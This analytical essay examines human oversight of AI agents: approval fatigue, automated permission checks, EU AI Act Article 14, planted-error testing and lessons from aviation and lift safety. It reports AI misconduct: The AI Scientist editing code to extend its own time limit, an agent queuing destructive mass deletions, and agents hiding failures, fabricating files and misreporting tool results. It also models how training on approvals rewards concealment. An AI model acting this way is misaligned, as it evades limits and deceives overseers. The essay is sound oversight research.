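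Agents don't ask about every action, though, and the number of prompts may be manageable. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day. Two hundred prompts at eight seconds each would take less than half an hour, but spread over an eight-hour day they would interrupt the developer about every two and a half minutes. For a person with one agent, the limit is probably attention rather than time.

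A person running several agents also has to remember what each one is doing and check the messages they send one another, which the first formula leaves out. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

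Nobody would read that log to check two city names, since looking up the birthplaces would be quicker. But a correct answer can come from a bad method. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result passed the automatic check. The researchers noticed the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer.

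An operator may also be unable to stop agents that belong to another organisation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene, and that when agents from different companies interact, no single company's controls reach the whole system. A shop can halt its own purchasing agent, for example, but not the supplier's agent that has already accepted the order and passed it to a warehouse.

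### Where the veto goes

One way to fit reviews into the time available is to send a person only the doubtful actions. If 5% of an agent's 240 actions an hour needed review and each took a minute, the agent would take up 12 minutes of the person's hour, and one person could cover five agents with no time to spare. But someone or something else has to decide which 5% the person sees.

In Claude Code's "auto mode", an automated check rather than the operator decides whether each action goes ahead. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, though people who had chosen a different default could keep it. Auto mode remained optional for large organisations at first, but Anthropic planned to change their default later. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in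 most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

A person still gets involved in a few situations:

- When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job, but it may ask the person instead.
- After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.
- The check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A person who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.
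- Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

At Gusto, which uses auto mode, the check has blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Most sessions may therefore finish without anyone being asked to decide anything, unless the agent asks a question.

The automated check can act faster than a person. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes on around two thousand computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed work in progress on hundreds of processors. The check stopped the commands before they ran. A person watching the log would have needed to understand them and react within moments. But the check can be wrong without anyone noticing, because nobody gets a prompt when it misses something. When the safety company Apollo Research tested it with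 artificial attacks, the check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic points out that these attacks were designed to defeat the check, so this isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use.

People now exercise their veto mostly before or after the agent works. Beforehand, users can add rules about what the agent may never do, and a company's administrators can set the default or turn auto mode off. Afterwards, someone can refuse to merge the finished code. At Nuro, another company that uses auto mode, agents work overnight and leave their changes for people to review in the morning.

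The operator can still reject the work at this final review, as long as nothing irreversible has happened overnight, but reviewing takes time. Anthropic reports that teams and organisations using auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. The figure compares those that chose the setting with others, so auto mode may not have caused all of the increase. If it did, reviewers have about a quarter more finished work to read because of it.

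### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to make human oversight possible. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, companies must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly;
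- remain aware of automation bias;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system through a "stop" button or something similar, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Stopping a machine can leave it in an unsafe state. The 737 MAX's switches halted MCAS, but on the Ethiopian flight they left the stabiliser badly set, so the crew had to keep pulling back on the controls to stay level. Similarly, stopping an AI agent halfway through moving customer records between databases can leave half the records in each. The operator needs a way to finish or undo the move as well as a stop button.

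The article covers knowledge and control fairly thoroughly, but it mentions authority only for biometric identification, where two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must usually confirm a match. An introductory note to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says more broadly that overseers should have all three where appropriate, and that the system shouldn't be able to override its built-in limits. Article 26 separately requires organisations using high-risk systems to give their overseers competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for review, so an employer could provide a stop button and training but still assign one person five agents to watch.

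Article 14 isn't yet binding. It was due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards were late:

| System | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed high-risk uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI that counts as high-risk under EU product-safety law | From 2 August 2028 |
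| High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Such systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

The listed uses are in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, although Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in these sectors counts as high-risk. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

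These rules probably don't cover an agent repairing a shop's checkout page, even if it could delete the shop's customer records. They might cover the same agent if an employer used it to rank job applicants. The Act mostly classifies systems by what they are for, but how hard an agent is to stop depends largely on how fast it acts and whether anyone can undo what it does.

### Is a right to stop worth having?

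Rules like Article 14 could do harm if they make a bad system look acceptable. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and found that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them. He also found that, because the policies assume people can do it, governments feel safe adopting faulty algorithms. The companies and agencies responsible can then shift the blame to the person who was supposed to catch the mistakes.

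The 737 MAX did not involve a government algorithm, but it shows how an assumption about human oversight can justify weaker safety requirements for a machine. Manufacturers rate each possible aircraft failure by its severity, and more severe failures carry stricter safety requirements. Boeing rated an unintended movement by MCAS as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would respond in time. It had tested that assumption only without the alerts that a broken sensor would set off.

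The person who was meant to intervene may also be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the responsibility, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447.

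After the 737 MAX crashes, some people questioned the pilots' ability, although the Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on Boeing 737s. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. Passi and Singh fear that people who supervise AI agents will also be formally accountable for decisions they had no practical way to see or change.

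An operator who serves as a crumple zone may still be partly at fault. The Tempe operator, for example, could have watched the road. Elish is concerned with how responsibility gets divided. An employer can divide the blame fairly only by asking whether the operator had the time, knowledge, authority and control to prevent the accident, and who decided how much of each the operator would have.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, overstates a similar criticism of Article 14 by saying there is no evidence that the oversight the article relies on works. People blocked most of the unrequested actions in Yan's experiment, and the Lion Air crew of 28 October stopped MCAS and landed. That flight might have crashed too if Boeing had left out the cut-out switches because pilots would usually fail to use them properly.

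A formal right to stop can also help when the other conditions are already met. An employee who sees that an agent is about to email the wrong customers may hesitate to halt it if a manager wants the work finished, and a legal duty to give overseers authority makes it easier to refuse. The right also forces the manufacturer to build a control, which an inspector can test by asking an overseer to halt the system during a busy hour. Since Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", a system with a stop button that nobody could use in time arguably doesn't comply.

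Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The proposal doesn't remove people from these systems, so it is compatible with a right to stop them. The disagreement is over whether overseers should count as a safeguard before anyone has tested them. Article 14 partly addresses Green's concern by treating oversight as a complement to the Act's other requirements, dealing especially with risks that remain after those have been met. But a company deciding how much to spend on the other safeguards may still assume, as Boeing did, that somebody will step in.

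### A machine that accepts being stopped

Some AI systems have tried to get around the limits that people set for them. Passi and Singh describe The AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its users could limit how long an experiment ran. During testing, when experiments passed the limit, the agent tried to edit the code to give itself more time instead of making the experiment faster. The limit stood in the way of the task, which could explain the agent's behavior without any intent to resist people. Because the limit was in a file that the agent could change, an operator couldn't rely on it to stop the agent.

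In September 2026 Microsoft proposed a rule against this kind of behaviour in a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Under such a code, The AI Scientist should have reported that the experiment had run out of time.

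Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft is evidence of what the company wants, but tests will have to show whether its models behave this way when a rule prevents them from finishing a task. A limit that the agent has no permission to edit is safer because it doesn't depend on the training having worked. Even if a model always obeyed a shutdown command, somebody would still have to notice the problem in time and be allowed to give the command.

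## What keeps a supervisor able to intervene?

Pilots switch off the autopilot to stay in practice, and airports show baggage screeners fake bombs to check whether they are still looking. Employers could adapt both methods for people who supervise AI agents. But keeping a skill fresh won't help a supervisor who has no time to use it, and most trials of these methods come from aviation.

### Does overseeing wear out the overseer?

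Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". This extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents: people keep the knowledge and judgement needed to check work by doing it themselves, and they lose that practice when an agent does it for them.

The phrase is slightly wrong about the cause. People lose practice because they delegate the work, and someone who delegated everything and checked nothing would lose at least as much. There is also much stronger evidence that AI use harms skill in learners than in experienced workers. The claim is more accurate about attention, since people who watch for a long time can get tired or come to believe that checking is pointless.

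Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They rely partly on early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity, but this does not show that those people would miss an agent's mistake.

They also describe how tired supervisors could make the agents worse. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents by signals such as how often users disapprove. A tired supervisor may approve a bad plan because it reads well, even though an alert one would reject it. If developers count that approval as a success, training can push the agent towards confident, easily skimmed plans, which are harder to check.

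Suppose an agent can't finish a task. It can admit this, and users approve the honest report with probability $a$. Or it can write a summary that hides the failure, which users approve unless they notice, with probability $d$. Training on approvals favours hiding the failure when

$$1 - d > a$$

If users approve 30% of honest reports and catch 80% of the misleading summaries that hide failures, they approve 20% of the misleading summaries, so an agent gets more approval by being honest. If tired users catch only 40%, they approve 60% of the misleading summaries, twice the rate for honest reports.

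Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and haven't shown that it happens in a deployed agent, but they cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files. They also note that companies are moving towards feedback from AI models. That would weaken this loop, although an AI grader that doesn't check work thoroughly could create the same incentive.

### Practice without the machine

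The obvious remedy for a skill that fades through disuse is to keep using it. AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills* reports that in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand, citing an increase in handling errors. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) recommends that pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially an entire flight. The captain decides when this is sensible, considering the weather, traffic and the state of the crew.

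The FAA warns against practice quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them, which suggests that it knew of no well-supported figure. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an aviation safety advisory from RASG-PA, reports a survey whose 5,650 respondents broadly agreed that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice, but this is professional opinion. The studies linking pilots' recent practice to finer control are better evidence, though not proof.

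The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion essay from July 2026, says employers should require structured practice without AI, "just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot". The comparison overstates the aviation rule. American airline pilots must train in some manual manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall, but the FAA recommends hand flying on ordinary flights without requiring it.

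What people practise also matters. The FAA wants pilots to be able to switch off the flight director as well as the autopilot, so that they practise working out where to steer. In tests by Casner and colleagues, pilots had more trouble with navigation and diagnosis than with handling the aircraft. By analogy, a programmer would probably gain more from tracking down a bug without an agent than from typing out routine code.

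If an agent makes someone $k$ times as productive, and they spend a share $p$ of their hours working without it, the share of output lost is

$$p\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

If an operator spends half a day of a five-day week practising without the agent, output falls by 5% when the agent doubles productivity and by 8% when it multiplies productivity by five. The loss therefore grows as agents improve, and an employer with a deadline will be tempted to cancel the practice. Practising only on easy days also fails, because the operator may have to take over on a difficult one.

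### Giving the task back at intervals

A supervisor can also do the machine's job for a few minutes in the middle of a watch, mainly to counter automation complacency. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this directly, using much the same simulated flight tasks as the 1992 experiment, again with an automatic system watching the gauges. People worked for three half-hour sessions, and everyone was poor at noticing the automatic system's failures during the first 40 minutes.

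One group then had to watch the gauges unaided for ten minutes. In a second group, only the people who had been doing badly had to do this. When the automatic system took over again, both groups caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken the task back. The improvement lasted into the later blocks, but the experiment ended soon afterward, so the result can't show how often someone would need to repeat the exercise in a working week.

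Ten minutes out of 90 is not much time, but the timing matters. Someone who is already overloaded needs less work, and systems that adjust automatically can also reduce it. In an experiment by Parasuraman and two co-authors (2009), people supervised several uncrewed vehicles. Target-recognition software worked better when it switched on only after a person began missing changes on the screen than when it stayed on throughout.

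In *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that systems which shift work between people and machines reliably reduce workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety. But Hilburn cautions that the early evidence came mostly from control and monitoring tasks. A person can read four gauges at a glance, but a programmer who takes over from a coding agent may need most of a ten-minute turn to find out what it has changed. Diagnosing the next failing test before the agent does might be a better exercise.

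An employer who wants to give the task back only to people who are missing errors also has to identify those people, which is hard without a list of the missed errors.

### Planted errors

Airports show baggage screeners fake threats to measure their performance and keep them alert, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. A system called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray images of about 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. The screener finds out at once whether they caught it, and the airport records the result.

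*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) analysed four years of data from one airport, including 1.2 million planted images and 1,194 covert tests in which someone tried to smuggle a real object past the screeners. Screeners who did better on the planted images also caught more of the real objects. But a fair score took about 100 planted images per person, and about 205 by the last half-year, probably because average scores had risen and the differences between screeners had shrunk.

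It is less clear that planted images make people better at finding real threats. In a laboratory experiment, Buser had 71 professional screeners inspect one set of bags in which an eighth contained a threat, and another in which half did. When threats were common, the screeners caught more of them but also rejected more harmless bags. Buser's interpretation is that they became readier to reject a bag, and no better at telling a bomb from a hairdryer. On that assumption, the results fit the relation

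$$z(H) = c + 0.65\,z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of threats caught, $F$ is the share of harmless bags rejected, $z$ converts each share to a position on a normal curve, and $c$ represents the screener's ability. For example, a screener who rejects 5% of harmless bags and catches 70% of threats could catch 85% just by becoming more suspicious, but would then reject 20% of harmless bags.

That trade may still be worthwhile for someone approving an agent's requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful and an employer plants fakes in another 2%, the reviewer will see a request that should be rejected about 20 times as often. At 200 requests a day, the reviewer would see four fakes a day and take 25 working days to reach 100. Anthropic used essentially this method to measure its testers, but it planted only one command per person. That is enough to score a group, but far too few to score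 an individual.

The fakes also have to be convincing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 projected images. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Screeners spotted misaligned objects more easily, but the overall effect was small. Without them, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

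Planting errors in code adds a risk that a reviewer will miss one and let it into the product. The employer therefore has to record every planted error and remove it afterwards.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

People who have already written down their own judgement are less likely to show automation bias, which is accepting a machine's suggestion just because it is in front of them. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people who received AI advice on changing the ingredients of a meal. One version of the task had people decide before they saw the advice, and others made them wait for it or ask for it.

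Taken together, these versions led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most, so if an employer lets staff choose their own settings, few may choose those versions.

The experiment involved one suggestion at a time. A supervisor can't predict each of an agent's 240 actions an hour. But before reading the agent's plan, the supervisor could write down which files the fix should change or, before running the program, what it should output.

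The more recent experiment on silent defects by Dissanayake and colleagues indirectly supports this. Participants who checked something specific to the task's requirements fixed 26 of 40 defects (65%), while those who made no such check fixed 2 of 31 (6%). More capable participants may have been more likely to think of a specific check, so requiring such checks would probably help less than this difference suggests. People also can't commit to a useful answer unless they know enough to form one.

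### Reviewing plans and finished batches

Approving a plan or a finished piece of work replaces dozens of small decisions with one. This reduces approval fatigue and lets the reviewer see whether related changes make sense together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent complete a logical unit of work and then present all its changes at once.

People reject plans more often than single requests, but we don't yet know whether they would catch a dangerous step in a plan. To find out, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans and count how many people notice them. An agent can also depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers trust the plan to show what the agent will do, so approving it may lead them to check the result less carefully.

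Reviewing a batch afterwards avoids that problem but comes too late for anything irreversible. Several agent platforms therefore treat different actions differently:

- OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks altogether.
- Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or hand control back so the person can change the details of an action.
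- LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject an action.

Letting the supervisor edit a proposed action also helps, because someone who can correct an email's recipient doesn't have to choose between sending it to the wrong person and abandoning the task. These designs still depend on somebody classifying actions correctly.

### Breaks, rotation and second reviewers

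The European Union limits baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they take a ten-minute break or move to another task. The rule is probably based more on laboratory experiments on vigilance than on studies of baggage screening. Buser tested it by having one group of screeners work for an hour without a break while another took a break every 20 minutes. The breaks made no difference to detection, but screeners who took them reported less distress.

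Buser then let 22 airport screeners work for up to an hour at a time over four months. Their sessions averaged about 35 minutes. They caught fewer planted threats later in a session, but only when they were inspecting many images per minute. They could stop whenever they felt tired, though, so the longest sessions may have come from people who were coping well.

These results suggest limiting the pace of review as well as its length. In an earlier airport study that Buser cites, detection fell by two percentage points over half an hour when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute. A supervisor reading every action of two agents, each acting every 15 seconds, would have to read eight a minute. The comparison is loose, because screeners make a decision about every bag and often find forbidden items such as liquids, which may help keep them alert.

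Rotation gives people a change of task as well as a rest. But the incoming supervisor doesn't know what the agent has been doing, and the plant operators Bainbridge described needed up to half an hour to get a feel for a process. For a long-running agent, frequent rotation could replace a tired supervisor who understands the work with a rested one who doesn't.

The person approving the work often wants it finished, and a separate reviewer can address that problem. Mitchell and colleagues propose that the overseer shouldn't benefit from approving the output. A second reviewer may also catch defects the first one misses. If two reviewers each independently found 39% of silent defects, together they would find 63% ($1 - 0.61^2$).

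In practice they would probably find fewer, because some defects are hard for everyone to spot and each reviewer may rely on the other. Airports make it less likely that both checks miss the same thing by having a second person search a doubtful bag by hand, which can reveal what an X-ray image hides. A software team could do the same by having one person read the code and another try to break the program.

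### Watching the supervisor

Most of these remedies appear in the inventory that Mitchell and colleagues compiled for companies that build or use agents:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The operator decides first, or chooses whether to see the AI's answer at all |
| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do alone, batch review, automated pre-checks |
| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors, tracking how long reviews take and how often the operator disagrees |
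| Training and exercises | Working without AI, learning which errors to expect |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shifts |
| Role design | Reviewers with relevant expertise, no stake in approval and no output targets |

Two of the monitoring proposals are new and untested. One would track whether a reviewer asks for more information as the stakes rise. The other would track whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, which could reveal the feedback loop. The second measure would be hard to interpret, though, because summaries might also get shorter late in the day if the remaining work is easier.

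Mitchell and colleagues also recommend combining several remedies, but they tested no combination. They concede that behavioural monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may adjust their behaviour to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing better. For example, if a company penalises approvals that take less than ten seconds, a reviewer can leave the prompt open and look at something else.

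### Three practices in one laboratory

In their fieldwork, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory team with the time and expertise to check agents' work. The team gives agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks and examines how they perform. Passi and Singh distinguish three practices: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering the agent before it starts.

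The team found in an audit that an agent had used one fruit fly to represent a whole group. Passi and Singh warn against replacing audits with the agent's own account of its reasoning, which can be incomplete or wrong. They want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it.

The lead researcher, called Ryo in the paper, monitored the work using a few signs that an expert can read quickly. One task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. These alternate in a walking fly, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in opposition, something has already gone wrong. A second plot showed the leg's speed, with a line at 20 marking the cut-off below which the leg counts as on the ground.

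But these plots can look right when the answer is wrong. The programming language Python starts numbering list items at zero, while MATLAB starts at one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame without causing an error message or visibly changing the plot. The team also usually ran the agents first and examined the results later, so the example shows less about live supervision than the word "monitoring" suggests.

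Steering can prevent some mistakes by limiting what an agent may access or telling it how to do the work. The team disagreed about how much to tell the agent. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run. For an ordinary user, a maximal prompt also means that somebody has to work out the method before delegating the task.

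Passi and Singh conclude that employers should decide in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its access or demand a rerun, and should give those people time for the job. They also want buyers to insist on access to an agent's logs after an incident. Their cases explain well how errors escape notice, but come from a team whose job was to evaluate agents. The cases can't show how often even this team missed errors, or whether a busy office would catch as many.

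### Human attention or automated checks?

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to putting this much effort into human overseers. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, while an agent asks people to authorise actions in the middle of a changing plan. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail. Experienced Claude Code users have already changed how they supervise, though the usage data doesn't show whether they now catch more problems or fewer.

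The second objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that they can't help a reviewer who is exhausted or lacks the expertise to follow them.

The third objection is that well-aligned AI won't need vigilant overseers. Their main reply is that training on users' preferences doesn't reliably produce such AI, because people prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical. That is a good argument against measuring quality by approval, but it has less force against a separate automated check that developers test on known dangerous actions, regardless of whether users like it.

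The more practical version of the opposing view is that a company should spend its next dollar on automated checks instead of human attention. For dangerous commands, the evidence favours this view. Anthropic's check stopped 89% of the planted commands, while its testers stopped 14%. If training, breaks or planted errors doubled the testers' rate, they would still let through nearly three-quarters. An automated check also isn't affected by boredom, and it can review every action of five agents at once.

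But that comparison covers only commands that are dangerous in themselves, not harmless-looking work that uses the wrong method or solves the wrong problem. The trials of human remedies found that people can improve at watching gauges or resist bad advice about a meal, but didn't measure whether the same remedies help someone catch a coding agent's mistakes.

The two approaches also depend on each other. Mitchell and colleagues include automated pre-checks in their own inventory, and someone has to decide what those checks should test for. Now that the laboratory's team knows about the one-fly shortcut, for example, it can write a test that counts the flies in the average, and no one has to check for that shortcut by hand again. But that test wouldn't detect an error that shifted every label by one frame.

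## How far does the record of older machines apply to AI agents?

The history of spinning mules, machine tools, process plants and aircraft suggests four predictions about people who supervise AI agents:

- Approval becomes routine.
- The skill needed to judge the work fades, or never forms.
- The power to veto an action passes to designers, owners or another machine.
- A skilled human role lasts longest where the work varies and errors are costly.

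Evidence from a few industries can't establish a general law, and AI agents differ from spinning mules in ways that could make any of these predictions wrong. Automatic lifts and airline safety also turned out better than the predictions might suggest.

### The four predictions

In flight simulations in the early 1990s, people using an automatic system of constant reliability were missing many of its failures after about 20 minutes. Approving agents' actions may become routine too. When Anthropic planted commands for testers to catch, those who had seen 50 or more prompts stopped fewer of them. That comparison was between different people, so the developer site Hyrax overstates the result in calling it "approval fatigue in precise quantitative form".

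People also skip some checks on purpose. Before their experiment on silent defects, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been doing well. One said the problem was discipline rather than awareness. Another admitted that when they were really busy, they might not notice they had stopped checking.

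The prediction about skill rests partly on the airline pilots who could still handle a 747 but got lost without the flight computer. There is good evidence that beginners learn less when they delegate to AI, but little evidence that experienced workers lose what they know. One of the 12 interviewees felt that their coding was getting rusty, but that is only an impression. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If disuse harms experienced programmers' skills, that much delegation should cause a measurable decline within a year or two.

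Machine-shop managers moved decisions about feeds and speeds from the machinist to a programmer, and some locked the dials. The same transfer is happening openly with agents. An automated check now decides most of Claude Code's permission requests by default, and Anthropic has stopped charging individual and team users for the extra computing it needs, which removes one small reason to approve by hand. This prediction has the most support of the four, but the transfer isn't necessarily bad, since the check stopped far more of the planted commands than people did.

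Mills kept hand-guided spinning mules longest for the finest yarn, where breakages were frequent and mistakes expensive. There is little evidence yet on whether companies will likewise keep skilled reviewers of AI agents longest where errors are frequent and expensive. Anthropic advises reviewing high-stakes changes by hand, but that isn't evidence that companies do so.

Jobs tend to survive automation in some form. *Number of US Occupations Automated Since 1950* (Harthorne, 2017) reports economist James Bessen's finding that, of 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, automation had eliminated only one, the lift operator. Another 32 disappeared because demand fell, and five because their technology became obsolete. But a job title can survive while the work changes completely, as the mule spinner's did.

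| Prediction | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Approval becomes routine | Developers who meet planted dangerous requests in their own work catch as many after six months as in the first week |
| Skill fades or never forms | Programmers who have delegated most of their coding for two years find faults without AI as well as similar programmers who kept writing code |
| The veto passes elsewhere | As agents improve, people decide in advance on a growing share of high-risk actions |
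| Skilled roles last longest in varied, costly work | Companies drop experienced reviewers from payment systems sooner than from routine website edits, with no rise in losses |

### Where the comparison fails

A spinning mule repeated one short cycle, and anyone nearby could see when a thread broke, so the minder got constant practice and immediate feedback. An agent may fix a payment bug in the morning and rewrite a search page in the afternoon, and an error in either can stay hidden for months.

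An agent's varied work is harder to hand over to a fixed check, but it should hold a supervisor's attention better than a thousand identical cycles. Silent errors probably have the opposite effect, because nothing reminds the supervisor to look and they never learn which approvals were mistakes. Visible failures do remind people to check. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily spotted faulty code when the tests failed, and one of the earlier interviewees started checking again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

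An agent can also ask for help and explain itself, which no mule could do. A good explanation could reduce the out-of-the-loop problem by giving the operator the reasons behind a decision, but explanations can be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which a model's stated reasoning didn't reflect what had driven its actions. They also describe agents inventing tools that don't exist or misreporting what a real tool returned, and cite a finding that efforts to improve models' reasoning made this problem worse.

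Aircraft instruments can mislead people too, but a 747 has several altimeters, so a pilot can compare them. An agent's work and its summary of the work come from the same model, so it means little if they agree. The operator needs evidence the agent didn't write, such as the database's own record of what changed.

Copies of one model can share a fault. Minders adjusted their mules until each worked a little differently, so a bad setting usually spoiled the yarn on only one machine. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of making a serious error on a given day, for an average of ten errors a day. If the errors are independent, more than 20 will occur on fewer than one day in 500, so a team that can deal with 20 a day will nearly always cope. If every copy has the same fault, and something triggers it in all of them on one day in a hundred, the average is still ten a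 day, but all 1,000 errors happen on the same day.

An automated check built on the same model might also miss these faults. Other machines can share faults too, as the 737 MAX fleet did through its common MCAS design. But an AI developer can correct a shared fault in every copy at once, whereas a mill had to adjust its spinning mules one by one.

### Is supervising agents a new skill?

If supervising agents is a skill of its own, as minding a spinning mule was, practice could make up for some of what people lose when they stop doing the work.

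The evidence usually cited for agents is Anthropic's finding that people interrupt more as they gain experience, with interruptions rising from 5% of turns to 9%. gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) says that experienced users give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more, and calls this perfectly logical. The Decoder says that they "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are defensible, because the rate nearly doubles but remains low.

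Neither description shows that people have become better supervisors. According to gu-log, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks inside Anthropic doubled between August and December, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent needed less help, and Anthropic's engineers presumably hadn't become worse at supervising. The number of interventions therefore depends on the agent as well as the person. Counting messages doesn't measure how well people supervise either, because, as one of the 12 interviewees pointed out, a long conversation can consist mostly of "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

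Tests with known errors are more useful, but their results are mixed. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people received feedback and got better at fixing silent defects, but previous experience with agents made no detectable difference. Perhaps practice helps mainly when people find out what they missed, which rarely happens in ordinary work with an agent. A better test would test the same supervisors on planted errors at the start and again after a year, using the same agent.

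### Automatic lifts

Lift operators once drove the car, stopped it level with the floor and opened and closed the doors, but lifts were still dangerous. Coroners recorded 401 deaths on passenger and freight lifts in Chicago and the surrounding county between December 1904 and March 1916. About four in five victims fell down the shaft or died between the moving car and a floor, wall or door.

An interlock makes both kinds of accident much less likely. It keeps the landing door locked unless the car is there, and keeps the car still unless the door is shut and locked. In *Results of a Survey of Elevator Interlocks*, a study for the US Bureau of Standards, Oakes and Dickinson (1921) estimated that well-designed interlocks might prevent 73.8% of fatal lift accidents. Ordinary door latches were no substitute, since about 30% of those they surveyed were out of order.

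But people could defeat an interlock. Lifts had an emergency switch that let the car run without the interlock during a fire or breakdown. In one survey in uptown New York, inspectors checked 504 landings and found 148 unprotected because somebody had left the switch on when nothing was wrong. Another 131 were unprotected because of a breakdown. In downtown office buildings with excellent maintenance, inspectors found faulty devices at only two of 1,926 landings. Oakes and Dickinson recommended a switch that worked only while the operator held it, so that nobody could leave it on.

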